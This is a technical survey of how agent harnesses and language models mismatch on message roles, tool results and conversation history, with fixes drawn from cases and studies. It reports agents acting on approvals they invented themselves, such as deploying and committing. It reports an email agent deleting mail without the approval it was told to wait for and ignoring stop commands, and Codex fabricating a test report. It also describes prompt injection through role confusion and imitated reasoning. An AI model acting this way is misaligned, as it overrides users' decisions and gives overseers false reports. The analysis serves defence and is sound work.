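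*Avoid hang when tool's process spawns grandchild that shares stderr/stdout*, a November 2025 change to Codex, addresses this kind of hang by waiting at most two seconds for the pipes to close. If they stay open, Codex stops reading them and discards the output it had collected from them. The leftover process keeps running, and the test that accompanies the change has to kill it separately. The result the model receives therefore shows that the command timed out, but not that part of it is still running. If the model runs the command again, two copies may change the same files.

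## Message roles and system-prompt conventions

Models differ in which message roles they use and how much authority each role carries. A harness that follows one model's convention exactly can therefore give a message too much or too little authority when used with another model.

### How models rank roles

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher level when two instructions conflict. Developers and users cannot override rules at the root or system level, but the *Model Spec* (2025) allows them to change the defaults below those rules.

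OpenAI has changed the meaning of "system" as a message role. The *Model Spec* (2024) renamed the role that application developers had known as "system" to "developer", and gave OpenAI's own messages the role "platform". "System" now refers to a level above the developer, while most other vendors still use it for the instructions of whoever built the application. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have both roles, and the developer message holds what would go in the system prompt for other models.

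The 2024 document also stated that the application always sets a message's role, while the model generates the content. A model's own text therefore cannot become a user message unless the harness relabels it. The document described the user role as end users' input or "a catch-all for data", so even under OpenAI's convention a user message did not always come from the user.

According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the operator, the business that built the application. System messages take precedence in a conflict, and later system messages override earlier ones. In 2025, Anthropic's API had no system role for messages, only a separate field for a system prompt at the start. Anthropic later allowed system messages partway through a conversation, first only with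 Claude Opus 4.8 and then with several other models.

Models that accept the same message can give it different weight. Suppose a user types "don't push this to the main branch" while Claude is running tests. For most of these models, Anthropic recommends that the harness relay the user's words in a system message after the test results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message in that position, because Anthropic trained them to resist malicious instructions in tool results. For these two models, the harness should add the user's words to the user message that delivers the results. If the harness uses a system message with Sonnet 5.5 instead, the model could push the code after the user has forbidden it.

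Some open-weight models have no system role. Google trained Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 without one. Gemma 2's chat template raises an error when it receives a system message, and Gemma 3's puts the system message's text at the start of the first user message. If an operator's instructions limit refunds to $100 and a customer asks for $500, Gemma 3 receives both the limit and the request under the user role, and it can infer which takes priority only from their wording and order.

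An agent can also change models mid-conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that an automatic switch, such as a fallback after a refusal, can move the conversation to a model that does not accept system messages. If the harness converts those messages to user messages, the conversation continues, but the operator's rules lose their priority.

### Harness notices in the user role

Harnesses often put their own notices in the user role, partly because older APIs left few alternatives. Suppose that Claude has asked whether to deploy a website, and a background test run finishes before the user answers. The harness might report it like this:

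```json
{"role": "user", "content": "Background task \"run tests\" completed."}
```

Under the harness's convention, S(m) is a status report, but under Anthropic's, R(m) is something the user said, and it arrives just where Claude expects the answer to its question. The message is worded like a notice but labeled with the user role. Codex's message about the working directory and Qwen Code's proposed requests to resume a truncated file also have that role.

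Sometimes the harness acts on the wrong label. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code used to treat messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic notifications from other services) as keyboard input. In auto mode, which lets Claude Code run many actions without asking, such a message could approve a pending action. If Claude was waiting for permission to delete a test database, an hourly reminder to check the build might have counted as consent. A release fixed this by classifying these messages as task notifications.

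A harness can also give outside text an operator's authority. OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) describes such a flaw in the agent harness OpenClaw. Before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw could record a scheduled agent's output as a trusted system event even when an outside webhook had triggered the agent. An attacker could use this trusted status to make a prompt injection more effective. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* warns against the same error, because Claude follows system text as the operator's instructions. Web pages and tool output should stay in tool results.

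Fixing a compatibility problem can also change a message's authority. *Change role from "system" to "user" in prompt messages* (0xGosu, August 2025) proposed relabelling two prompt templates because Claude Code accepted only the user and assistant roles in prompts from outside tool servers. The prompts would then load, but the model would receive the template author's text as if the user had written it. This is acceptable if the user chose the template and knows its contents.

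### Claude's invented approvals

In 2026 several users reported that Claude had written a reply to itself and then acted as though the user had sent it. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code in January for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed five typos and then wrote: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" In another session, Claude asked whether to continue an unfinished search for flights, replied "That's enough, thanks!" and stopped.

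Dwyer usually ran Claude Code with its permission prompts turned off, so there was probably no check between the invented approval and the deployment. He could reverse the damage by correcting the typos and publishing again.

In April he collected more serious cases in *Claude mixes up who said what*. A Reddit user's Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is a powerful computing chip), then attributed the instruction to the user. In another transcript, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as permission to save the changes to the project's history.

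Similar messages appeared in long unattended runs. Young reports on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs in a loop, sometimes wrote messages beginning with "Human:" and followed them, some of which changed how it monitored the runs. Young saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A commenter described a similar case from March. Claude asked whether to commit some work, a notice appeared that a background agent had finished, and the next line began "Yes, please commit." The user interrupted before Claude changed anything.

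The best-diagnosed case comes from Cursor. In May 2026 a user reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that Claude Opus 4.7 had offered several options and then received the reply "我选B" ("I choose B"), which the user had never sent. The agent acted on it. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The editor sometimes added a message telling the model to continue an interrupted reply, even when the reply was complete. The model also repeated the tags that Cursor puts around user messages, and Cursor did not escape them, so the repeated text could look like a real user message. Together, the bugs created a loop that used up the user's quota. The user did not report any damaged files.

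### Harness labelling or model confusion

Dwyer first suspected that the harness labelled Claude's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude was so sure that the user had spoken. After his April article attracted attention, people reported similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. It seemed to happen most when a conversation had nearly filled the context window. A labelling fault in Claude Code could not explain the cases elsewhere, and Dwyer added these doubts to his article.

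The alternative explanation is that the model writes a plausible user reply within its own turn and then treats it as the user's. Models learn from many transcripts in which an answer follows a question, so a continuation in the user's voice is not surprising. The commenter's transcript on LessWrong supports this explanation. Claude Code prints one symbol before Claude's messages and another before the user's typed reply, and the line "Yes, please commit" has Claude's symbol. The harness therefore displayed the approval as Claude's text, although it may have sent something different to the model.

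Claude's own account of who said what cannot settle the question, because a model that has confused two speakers will also misreport them. An investigator needs the model's raw output and the next request that the harness sent. The two records allow these conclusions:

| Where the disputed sentence first appears | Its role in the next request | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's output | Assistant | Model confusion |
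| In the model's output | User | The model wrote it and the harness relabelled it |
| In the harness's request, with no matching keystrokes | User | The harness inserted it |

Replaying the logged request straight to the API, without the harness, would provide further evidence. If the model still invents a user reply, the harness's handling of the output is not the cause. The request could still contain a misleading notice, so the investigator should also replay it with that notice removed or moved to a system message.

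Cursor's staff described faults in both the model and the harness, and Anthropic's release notes suggest that Claude Code's harness can at least influence the behaviour. Its notifications about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to prevent Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This fix clarifies the notice without changing the model, so it is consistent with a fault in either the model or the harness.

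If the harness relabelled the text, S(m) differs from R(m), which is a contract mismatch. If the model invented an approval in its own turn and then called the deployment tool, the harness ran the call as written, so M(x) and H(x) were the same even though the action was unsafe. A harness can guard against both cases by accepting approval only from a keystroke or click, never from text in the conversation.

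### How models identify the speaker

Research on open-weight models suggests how a model could mistake its own text for a user's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role a model internally assigns to each token. They took ordinary web text with no obvious speaker and wrapped identical passages in the tags for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. For each model they used 1,250 passages. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. If h(t) is the model's internal state at token t, the score for the user role is:

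```
Userness(t) = P(role = user | h(t))
```

Each of the other roles has a corresponding score. Ye and colleagues tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b and found that the style of the text affected the scores much more than its tags did. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role. When they removed all the tags, it scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning text still scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role.

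They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, this time putting users' messages inside tool tags. The messages still scored between 76% and 88% for the user role and at most 20% for the tool role.

To see whether these scores affected behaviour, Ye and colleagues placed text that imitated a model's reasoning in user messages and tool results. Six OpenAI models then complied with harmful requests about 60% of the time, although they had almost always refused the same requests before. When the researchers rewrote the imitation in a different style but kept its argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They also ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained an instruction to leak a file. The agent followed the instruction in 2% of the trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest.

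The correlation is strong, but it is harder to show that role confusion causes the obedience, because rewording that raises Userness could also make an instruction more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that Userness predicts success even among instructions that claim to come from the same role. A LessWrong post, *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, describes an inconclusive independent attempt to test the causal claim on a single consumer graphics card.

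It is also unclear whether training can teach models to rely on labels. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, examined whether models trained to separate roles distinguish them or memorise known triggers. According to Ye and colleagues, the paper found that such training can teach a model to rely on a message's position instead. Ye and colleagues saw a related effect in their own probes, where the score for the system role fell steadily as text appeared later in the prompt, and adding system tags did not raise it. Anthropic's mid-conversation system messages require a model to rely on the label even when the message appears late. Ye and colleagues did not probe Claude, so their result does not show that these messages fail.

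Their findings are consistent with the invented approvals, since a model could treat text that sounds like a user as coming from the user, even inside an assistant message. But they tested user-style text in tool tags rather than assistant tags, on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their mechanism also explains only why a model would obey an invented reply, not why Claude wrote one.

### Codex 13491

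Roles can also mislead a model when a harness copies a conversation from one agent to another. Chen and colleagues describe a case in Codex, issue 13491, where a main agent called the orchestrator delegated work to a sub-agent:

1. The orchestrator created the sub-agent with the setting `fork_context=true`.
2. The harness copied the orchestrator's conversation into the sub-agent's prompt.
3. It added a handoff instruction telling the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its own task.
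4. The sub-agent ignored this instruction and behaved like another orchestrator.
5. It created sub-agents of its own, and the delegation became recursive.

The harness's convention treated the copied messages as background, but a copied user request still reads as a request, and the orchestrator's earlier replies read as the sub-agent's own. The sub-agent therefore received a long conversation in which it appeared to have been delegating work, followed by one instruction to stop. The behavior of both the harness and the model was understandable, which is why Chen and colleagues classify the failure as an agent-reactive bug, one that depends on the combination of a particular model response and a particular way of handling it.

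According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex creates a new agent only when the user explicitly asks. This rule might not have stopped the recursion, because a copied conversation can contain such a request. According to later documentation, project instructions can also trigger delegation, and ChatGPT may delegate without a request at the Ultra reasoning level. Copied project instructions could therefore have the same effect as a copied user request.

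Harnesses still commonly copy the parent agent's history to its sub-agents. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that a newer version of Codex's multi-agent system copies the parent's conversation by default but filters out reasoning and tool-call records. If the filter removes the calls that created earlier sub-agents, a new sub-agent may see the request to delegate but not that the orchestrator has already delegated. The user counted about 120 sub-agents in one conversation, but was worried about the cost of the copied text and did not report recursion.

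Stronger wording in the handoff might help some models. Removing the agent-creation tool from the sub-agent's tool list would be more reliable, provided the harness also rejects calls to unlisted tools. The sub-agent could still misunderstand its role, but it could not create further agents.

### A tool call that no model wrote

A harness that accepts the roles in a saved conversation without checking them can run an action without calling a model. The documentation for Strands Agents, Amazon's agent framework, warns of this in the Python version. An application can start an agent with a list of earlier messages, such as a saved session. If the last message is a tool call, the agent runs that tool before the model generates anything.

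This behaviour is presumably useful for resuming a session that stopped between a call and its result. It becomes dangerous when someone outside the application can edit the history, for example because a website accepts the earlier messages as part of each request. Whoever writes the last message chooses the tool and its arguments. No model wrote the call, so M(x) is "no action", while H(x) is whatever the message specifies. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection could not refuse, because the harness executes the call without running the model first.

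Strands recommends building the history only from messages that the application produced itself or kept in storage that only it can write to. An application that must accept outside history should remove any tool call at the end of that history and repeat until the last message contains none, because deleting one message can expose another call before it. This stops the outside history from triggering a tool directly, but a forged result earlier in the history can still lead the model to make a harmful call itself.

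### Prompts that do not transfer

A model may give a system prompt the intended authority but interpret its words differently from the model the developer wrote it for. Amazon's researchers found this while building Simple Strands Agent. A model that reasons for too long before acting may rely on assumptions about the files instead of checking them. Amazon Science reports that Claude models checked more when the prompt told them to "make 50+ tool calls" or said that the ideal number was 100. The exact number mattered little because it was only meant to push the model to act.

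Gemini and Grok models often took the prompt's number of tool calls literally and made empty calls to reach it. The researchers gave these models a more flexible sentence, "You should use tools as much as possible". They found no single prompt that struck the right balance for every model family.

Under the definition of a mismatch, the intended meaning, S(m), was "check your assumptions with tools", while R(m) for Gemini and Grok was "reach 50 calls". The empty calls wasted steps but were otherwise harmless. A similar target could do damage in an agent whose tools send emails or place orders, because each unnecessary call would have an effect outside the computer.

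A prompt may need to change even between versions of the same model. Anthropic reports that each Claude model behaves slightly differently and that it tunes Claude Code before every release. It began this work for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before release. The model tended to write longer replies than Opus 4.6, so one of the changes was to the system prompt, to make replies shorter. Independent harness developers may get access to a new model only on the day of release, when users can already select it with a prompt written for the old one.

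## Tool results and conversation history

A model's only information about what its tool calls did is the text the harness sends back. If that text is missing or misleading, the model's next call can be harmful even when the harness runs it as written.

### A payment whose response is lost

Suppose a model calls a tool to charge a customer $40. The payment service makes the charge, but the connection drops before its response arrives, and the harness reports a timeout to the model. The model would have received the same message if the request had never reached the service, so retrying could charge the customer twice, and stopping could leave the bill unpaid. A lost response from a deployment tool creates the same problem.

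Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, expresses the problem as an equation. If O(s) is what the model observes when the service is in state s, then:

```
O(charged) = O(not charged)
```

The model can base its decision only on what it observes, so it cannot act differently in the two states, even though they require different actions. A more capable model may be better at guessing which state is more likely, but better reasoning alone cannot guarantee the right action in both.

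A timeout means only that no response arrived. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, warn against confusing "no response" with "no effect". If a model takes the timeout message to mean that the call failed, it reads the message differently from what it means in the harness, so S(m) differs from R(m). If the model then retries a payment that had already gone through, the second charge is unsafe because the user authorised only one.

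The harness can also repeat a charge without involving the model, because many network libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout. M(x) is then one charge, while H(x) may be two. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested such hidden retries on agents using simulated payment, email and deployment services. Among runs with an injected fault, the share in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

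### Checking before trying again

An agent can use a status query to check with the service whether an operation took place. This works well when the operation has already finished. In Li's tests, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying, so when the response to a completed request was lost, they repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs.

When the original request was still in transit, the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs. They checked for a charge, found none and sent a second request, and then both went through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) also notes that a query can return the correct current state while an earlier request is still in transit.

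Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose an agent always completes the task within T seconds when its original request is lost. To do so, it must resend the request within that time. Now suppose the original is only delayed, by more than T + λ, where λ is the time the service takes to show a new charge in its records. Every check before the retry gives the same answer as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it. The delayed request then goes through as well.

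If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can avoid this by waiting that long, plus λ, before checking, but few services publish such a limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that assumed a limit of two minutes achieved exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an assumed limit of one hour achieved this in only 84%.

Being able to check an action's outcome sometimes made matters worse. The strongest models repeated 28% to 31% of actions whose outcomes they could look up, but only 13% of those whose outcomes they could not. Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator. The comparison somewhat overstates how well this works, because Li's simulated operator always knew what had happened. A real payment operator may know no more than the agent. *FinalityBench* (2026) includes pairs of payments that look identical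 in four separate systems, and even an authoritative query about them returns "unknown".

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but charging a card is not. An idempotency key makes a charge safe to repeat. The client attaches an identifier to the request and uses the same one if it tries again:

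```json
{"customer": "C-204", "amount": 40, "idempotency_key": "invoice-881-charge"}
```

When the service receives a key it has already recorded, it returns the original outcome instead of making another charge. The agent can therefore safely resend the request without knowing whether the first one succeeded.

Li changed the simulated services to accept a key for every action that needed one. The models used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. When the models retried a delayed request with its original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the model sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1".

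Models can also choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid and an invalid key for a timed-out request. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they labeled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they labeled it "Candidate recovery key". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the valid key every time. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry.

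The harness has to define "the same action" carefully. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. A retry that falls into the next period would get a new key and lose its protection. If the user wants two identical payments in the same period, the payments could share a key, and the service would make only one.

The service must also record the key early enough and keep it long enough. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) models a service that records a key only after the request has finished. If a retry arrives before then, both requests can take effect. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a draft internet standard for these keys lets each service decide how long to keep them. If an agent waits overnight for a person's approval, the key could expire before the agent retries,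 and the service would then treat the retry as a new payment.

### AFT-Bench

Wang's benchmark, AFT-Bench, measures how much such features help. It keeps the model, task, starting state and injected failure the same and changes only the tool's interface. In the lost-response test, for example, the service carries out the action but the benchmark discards the response. One interface shows the model a timeout with no guarantee about retries, while the other can recognise a repeated request as the same action.

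Wang ran the tests with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the pooled differences in percentage points. Each row is based on 72 matched pairs of runs, except the last, which is based on 144.

| Injected failure | What the stronger interface adds | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response is lost after the action | Recognition of repeated requests | 56.9 points fewer duplicate effects | 37.5 to 76.4 |
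| Data or permissions change before the action | Conditions that block an outdated or unauthorised action | 50.0 points fewer unsafe actions | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| The connection is interrupted | A way to resume the same call | 100 points more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| The running program loses its memory of the call | A lasting record of the call | 100 points more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| The tool reports the wrong outcome | A check of the actual state | 27.8 points fewer false final claims | 18.1 to 37.5 |

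Wang repeated the safety tests with SQLite, a real database program, to check that the results did not depend on the simulation. The weaker interfaces led to nine duplicate effects and three unsafe actions, and the stronger ones led to none.

The benefit also depended on the model. Checking the actual state reduced false final claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported outcomes cautiously. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained less from protection against duplicates. This fits Li's finding that strong models handle a lost response well when they can look up the outcome.

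AFT-Bench deliberately triggers each failure, so its percentages don't show how often these failures occur in practice. AFT-Bench and Li's study both show that agents take unsafe actions after lost responses in simulated services, but neither documents a real customer being charged twice. Real duplicates may be easy to miss, since Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they repeated an action.

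### Results cut short

A tool result can also arrive in full but be too long for the model. In CrewAI issue 3843, which Chen and colleagues describe, a user asked for a single database record and the agent retrieved ten thousand. The harness added them all to the conversation, which exceeded the model's context limit, and the agent crashed.

Harnesses can prevent this by shortening results. Codex, for example, can limit how many tokens it stores from each tool result, and *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) sets this limit to 12,000 in a sample configuration. Shortening becomes dangerous when the model can't tell that something is missing. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete every image that a website no longer uses. The agent searches for images still in use and finds 3,000, but the harness passes on only the first 1,000 without marking the cut. The model takes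 the other 2,000 to be unused and deletes them, which the user never authorised.

A note such as "showing 1,000 of 3,000 results" would give the model a reason to request the rest. The example is hypothetical, and there is no well-documented incident in which truncating results without a note led to a harmful action. Such truncation probably leads more often to a wrong answer or an unnecessary search.

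### Calls without results

Some APIs reject a conversation in which a tool call has no matching result. In Gemini CLI issue 13292, also from Chen and colleagues, the API returned an error because the numbers of calls and results differed. Every later prompt produced the same error, so the user could not continue the session. The error caused no unsafe action.

To avoid such errors, some harnesses insert a placeholder for the missing result. *PatchToolCalls*, a component of CloudWeGo's agent framework Eino, does this before each call to the model. The default placeholder contains the tool's name and a statement that the call was cancelled because a new message arrived before the tool finished. This is accurate if the user interrupted the call before it had any effect. But CloudWeGo also lists sessions whose results were lost when the harness restored them. In those sessions the tool may have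 finished, which would make the placeholder false. If the missing result were for a $40 charge that went through, the model would have a specific reason to believe that it hadn't, which is worse than an ambiguous timeout. The framework also saves the placeholder in the agent's history, so the error would carry over into later turns.

CloudWeGo reports no such incident, and developers can replace the default text. A safer placeholder would state that the result is missing and that the action may have taken effect.

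### What compaction removes

When a conversation approaches the model's limit, many harnesses compact it by replacing older messages with a summary. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex also keeps up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages, but discards the model's earlier replies, tool results and the contents of files it has read.

In Codex issue 5957, an agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness compacted the conversation. The summary left out those edits. The model behaved as if it had just started, drew up a new plan and waited for the user. Chen and colleagues classify this as a silent error because no warning appeared.

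The issue describes a loss of quality rather than an unsafe action, and Codex can often recover from this kind of loss. In *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, a user reports that Codex can reconstruct its progress if told to review the files and history first. But files record only some of an agent's work. If a summary omits an email or payment the agent has already sent, the project folder won't show it, and the model may send it again.

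Compaction can also remove the user's rules. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule such as never to email anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, each model received a request that would break the rule. With the full history, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models made a forbidden tool call in 30% of runs, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

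Three other models judged whether 81 of the summaries had kept the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary had kept it, but broke it in 40% of the other 63. The quality of the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries but in 53% with DeepSeek's.

The violations were unsafe tool calls, but they occurred in a simulation that kept summaries deliberately short. The violation rate was 28% when summaries were limited to 15 words and 7% when the limit was 300. Rules in the system message were preserved because the harness did not alter that message. Copying the other rules back into the conversation after each compaction reduced violations to zero and used only about 47 tokens.

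In the best-known real case, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent in February 2026 to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval. It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account of running to her computer because she could not stop the agent from her phone. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said that her large inbox had triggered compaction, which lost her instruction to wait.

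The cause of the unsafe action is less well established than the action itself. Yue had tried to remove all instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also mentions that the agent ignored new commands to stop, which the loss of an old instruction doesn't explain. A harness can guard against both problems by enforcing approval and stop commands in its own code, where a summary cannot remove them.

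### Which reasoning to send back

Many models write out their reasoning before they call a tool, and the harness may have to return that reasoning with the next request. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that stopped Claude Code from doing this properly. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic introduced a change to speed up resuming sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older thinking once, but the bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block.

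Claude could still see its earlier tool calls, but less and less of the reasoning behind them. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current task. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made strange choices of tools. The change also made Anthropic's servers reprocess text that they would otherwise have stored, which probably used up customers' usage limits faster.

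The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed thinking also hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. An odd choice of tool could do harm in principle, but Anthropic's account describes lost quality and mentions no unsafe action.

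Whether clearing old thinking is a mistake depends on the model. According to an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the API automatically removed thinking from earlier turns to leave more room for the conversation. In *lit anthropic thinking capabilities*, a set of personal notes, spinchange writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep all of it by default, as does Sonnet from version 4.6. Keeping it gives the model access to the reasons for its earlier calls, but takes up space. Training probably matters too, since a model trained with its old reasoning in view may do worse without it.

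Some APIs enforce their model's convention. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* tells developers to return all the reasoning in later requests that include tools, because the API rejects such requests without it. Xiaomi has a similar rule for its MiMo models, and *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* explains that missing reasoning leaves the model with an incomplete context. The code editor Zed once left out DeepSeek's reasoning and got an error, which König and Brandt corrected in *Fix DeepSeek Reasoner tool-call handling and add reasoning_content support*. The request failed before the model could act, so this error was safer than silently continuing with part of the history missing.

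Providers also format the reasoning differently. DeepSeek puts it in an ordinary field, while Anthropic includes an encrypted copy that the harness must return unchanged. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* warns that software written for OpenAI's format may not return Claude's thinking correctly, which causes tool calls to fail.

For some accounts and models, Anthropic also rejects a request if the harness changed anything that came before a block of thinking. Shortening an old tool result or inserting a missing one could therefore cause an error. The harness can instead drop the affected thinking and continue, and the API's response then lists the blocks that the model did not receive.

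## What studies of API misuse and agent bugs have found

The preceding sections describe individual bugs, many of which came to light because a user complained. Researchers have also collected hundreds of such bugs and sorted them by cause and effect. Their counts give some idea of which mismatches developers run into most often, although no study has counted unsafe actions.

### API misuse before agents

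API misuse means calling an interface in a way that breaks its contract, for example with an argument of the wrong type or before a required setup step. In ordinary software, code written by a programmer makes the calls. In an agent, the model also makes calls, choosing tools and arguments while the program runs.

In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) studied programmers' mistakes. They extracted 413 informal specifications, or contracts, from discussions of four machine-learning libraries on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The contracts programmers most often needed concerned either a single argument or the order of calls.

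Language models made contracts harder to write, since no specification states exactly what a model will produce. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined 100 open-source applications that combine a model with a searchable store of documents. They looked for integration failures, which are similar to contract mismatches in that each component works as specified but the combination fails. They counted a failure only if developers could reduce it by changing how the components interact, without retraining the model or patching a library.

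They found 546 defects and grouped them into 18 patterns. Of the applications, 77 had more than three types of defect. In 83 applications, nothing checked the format of the text going into the model. In 26, the model's output did not reliably suit the code that used it. For instance, one module of the document tool h2oGPT required JSON, but GPT-3 sometimes produced a Python tuple and the decoding failed.

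Shao and colleagues also gave 1,534 requests to DB-GPT, which turns questions into database queries. About 24% of the queries it wrote contained syntax errors, and simple rules or a second attempt with the error message could have fixed roughly a quarter of those. The applications date from May 2024, and current models would probably make fewer such errors. Most of the 18 patterns concern prompts, document search or computing resources, because few of these applications took actions on a user's behalf.

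### How 255 agent-reactive bugs were selected

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published the first study to focus on agent-reactive bugs, which depend on both the model's response and how the harness handles it. They searched the public issue trackers of two coding harnesses, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI, from the start of each tracker until April 2026. Many of the cases in earlier sections come from this study.

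| Issues remaining | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 8,523 | 12,662 | 9,314 | 1,874 | 32,373 |
| Report a bug | 6,290 | 4,434 | 6,365 | 1,072 | 18,161 |
| Steps to reproduce it include a model call | 2,428 | 2,802 | 5,308 | 750 | 11,288 |
| Received enough attention | 963 | 1,201 | 545 | 328 | 3,037 |
| Agent-reactive | 82 | 90 | 47 | 36 | 255 |

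The rule for "enough attention" differed between projects. Codex and Gemini CLI issues needed either a linked pull request (a proposed code change) or comments from at least three people other than the issue's author. LangChain issues needed both. CrewAI issues needed a linked pull request and a comment from one person other than the author.

Two of the researchers then read the 3,037 remaining issues. Each independently labelled a 5% sample, and they then merged their categories. They split the rest and discussed the uncertain ones, so most issues had only one initial reader. The study reports no score for how often the two agreed.

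The 255 bugs are 8.4% of the issues that received enough attention. The trackers don't record how many model calls succeeded, so this percentage can't be read as a failure rate. Each bug counts once, no matter how often it breaks a call or how many users respond to it. LangChain issue 1358, the parser error with Flan-T5, counts once despite drawing 81 comments and 124 thumbs-up reactions. The attention rule removed another 8,251 issues, and agent-reactive bugs may be more or less common among those.

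### Silent errors and other symptoms

The most common symptom was a silent error, in which the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong and nothing warns the user.

| Symptom | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Error message shown in place of a normal reply | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
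| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Codex issue 6562 shows why silent errors are hard to notice. The agent made up an entire test, reporting that it had started the project's development server with `pnpm dev`, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to the tools this would require, and the harness had no record of such calls.

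The model requested no action and the harness ran none, so M(x) and H(x) were the same and there was no contract mismatch. The model's inaccurate report could still cause harm if it led the user to release the code. To discover the error, the user had to compare the report with the log of tool calls. A harness could make this easier by displaying its own list of executed calls beside the model's report.

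Retry loops are more visible. In Gemini CLI issue 5629, the model tried to replace a passage, but its copy of the old text did not exactly match the file, so the edit tool reported zero matches. The model kept rereading the file and repeating the mistake until it reached the iteration limit or the user closed the session. Refusing the edit protected the file but didn't help the model correct its request.

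The same model behaviour can produce different symptoms in different harnesses. When a tool argument is unexpected, LangChain often passes on the Python exception, and 11 of its 12 bugs of this kind were crashes. CrewAI often shows the raw error as the tool's output, and did so in five of seven cases. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model, which lets the model correct the call but can also start a loop. The number of crashes is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a crash may stop an action that a more tolerant harness would have run.

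### Triggers and repairs

Chen and colleagues also sorted the bugs by the model behaviour that triggered them and recorded how the developers responded.

| Trigger | Bugs | Most common symptom | Harness fix merged | Blamed on the model |
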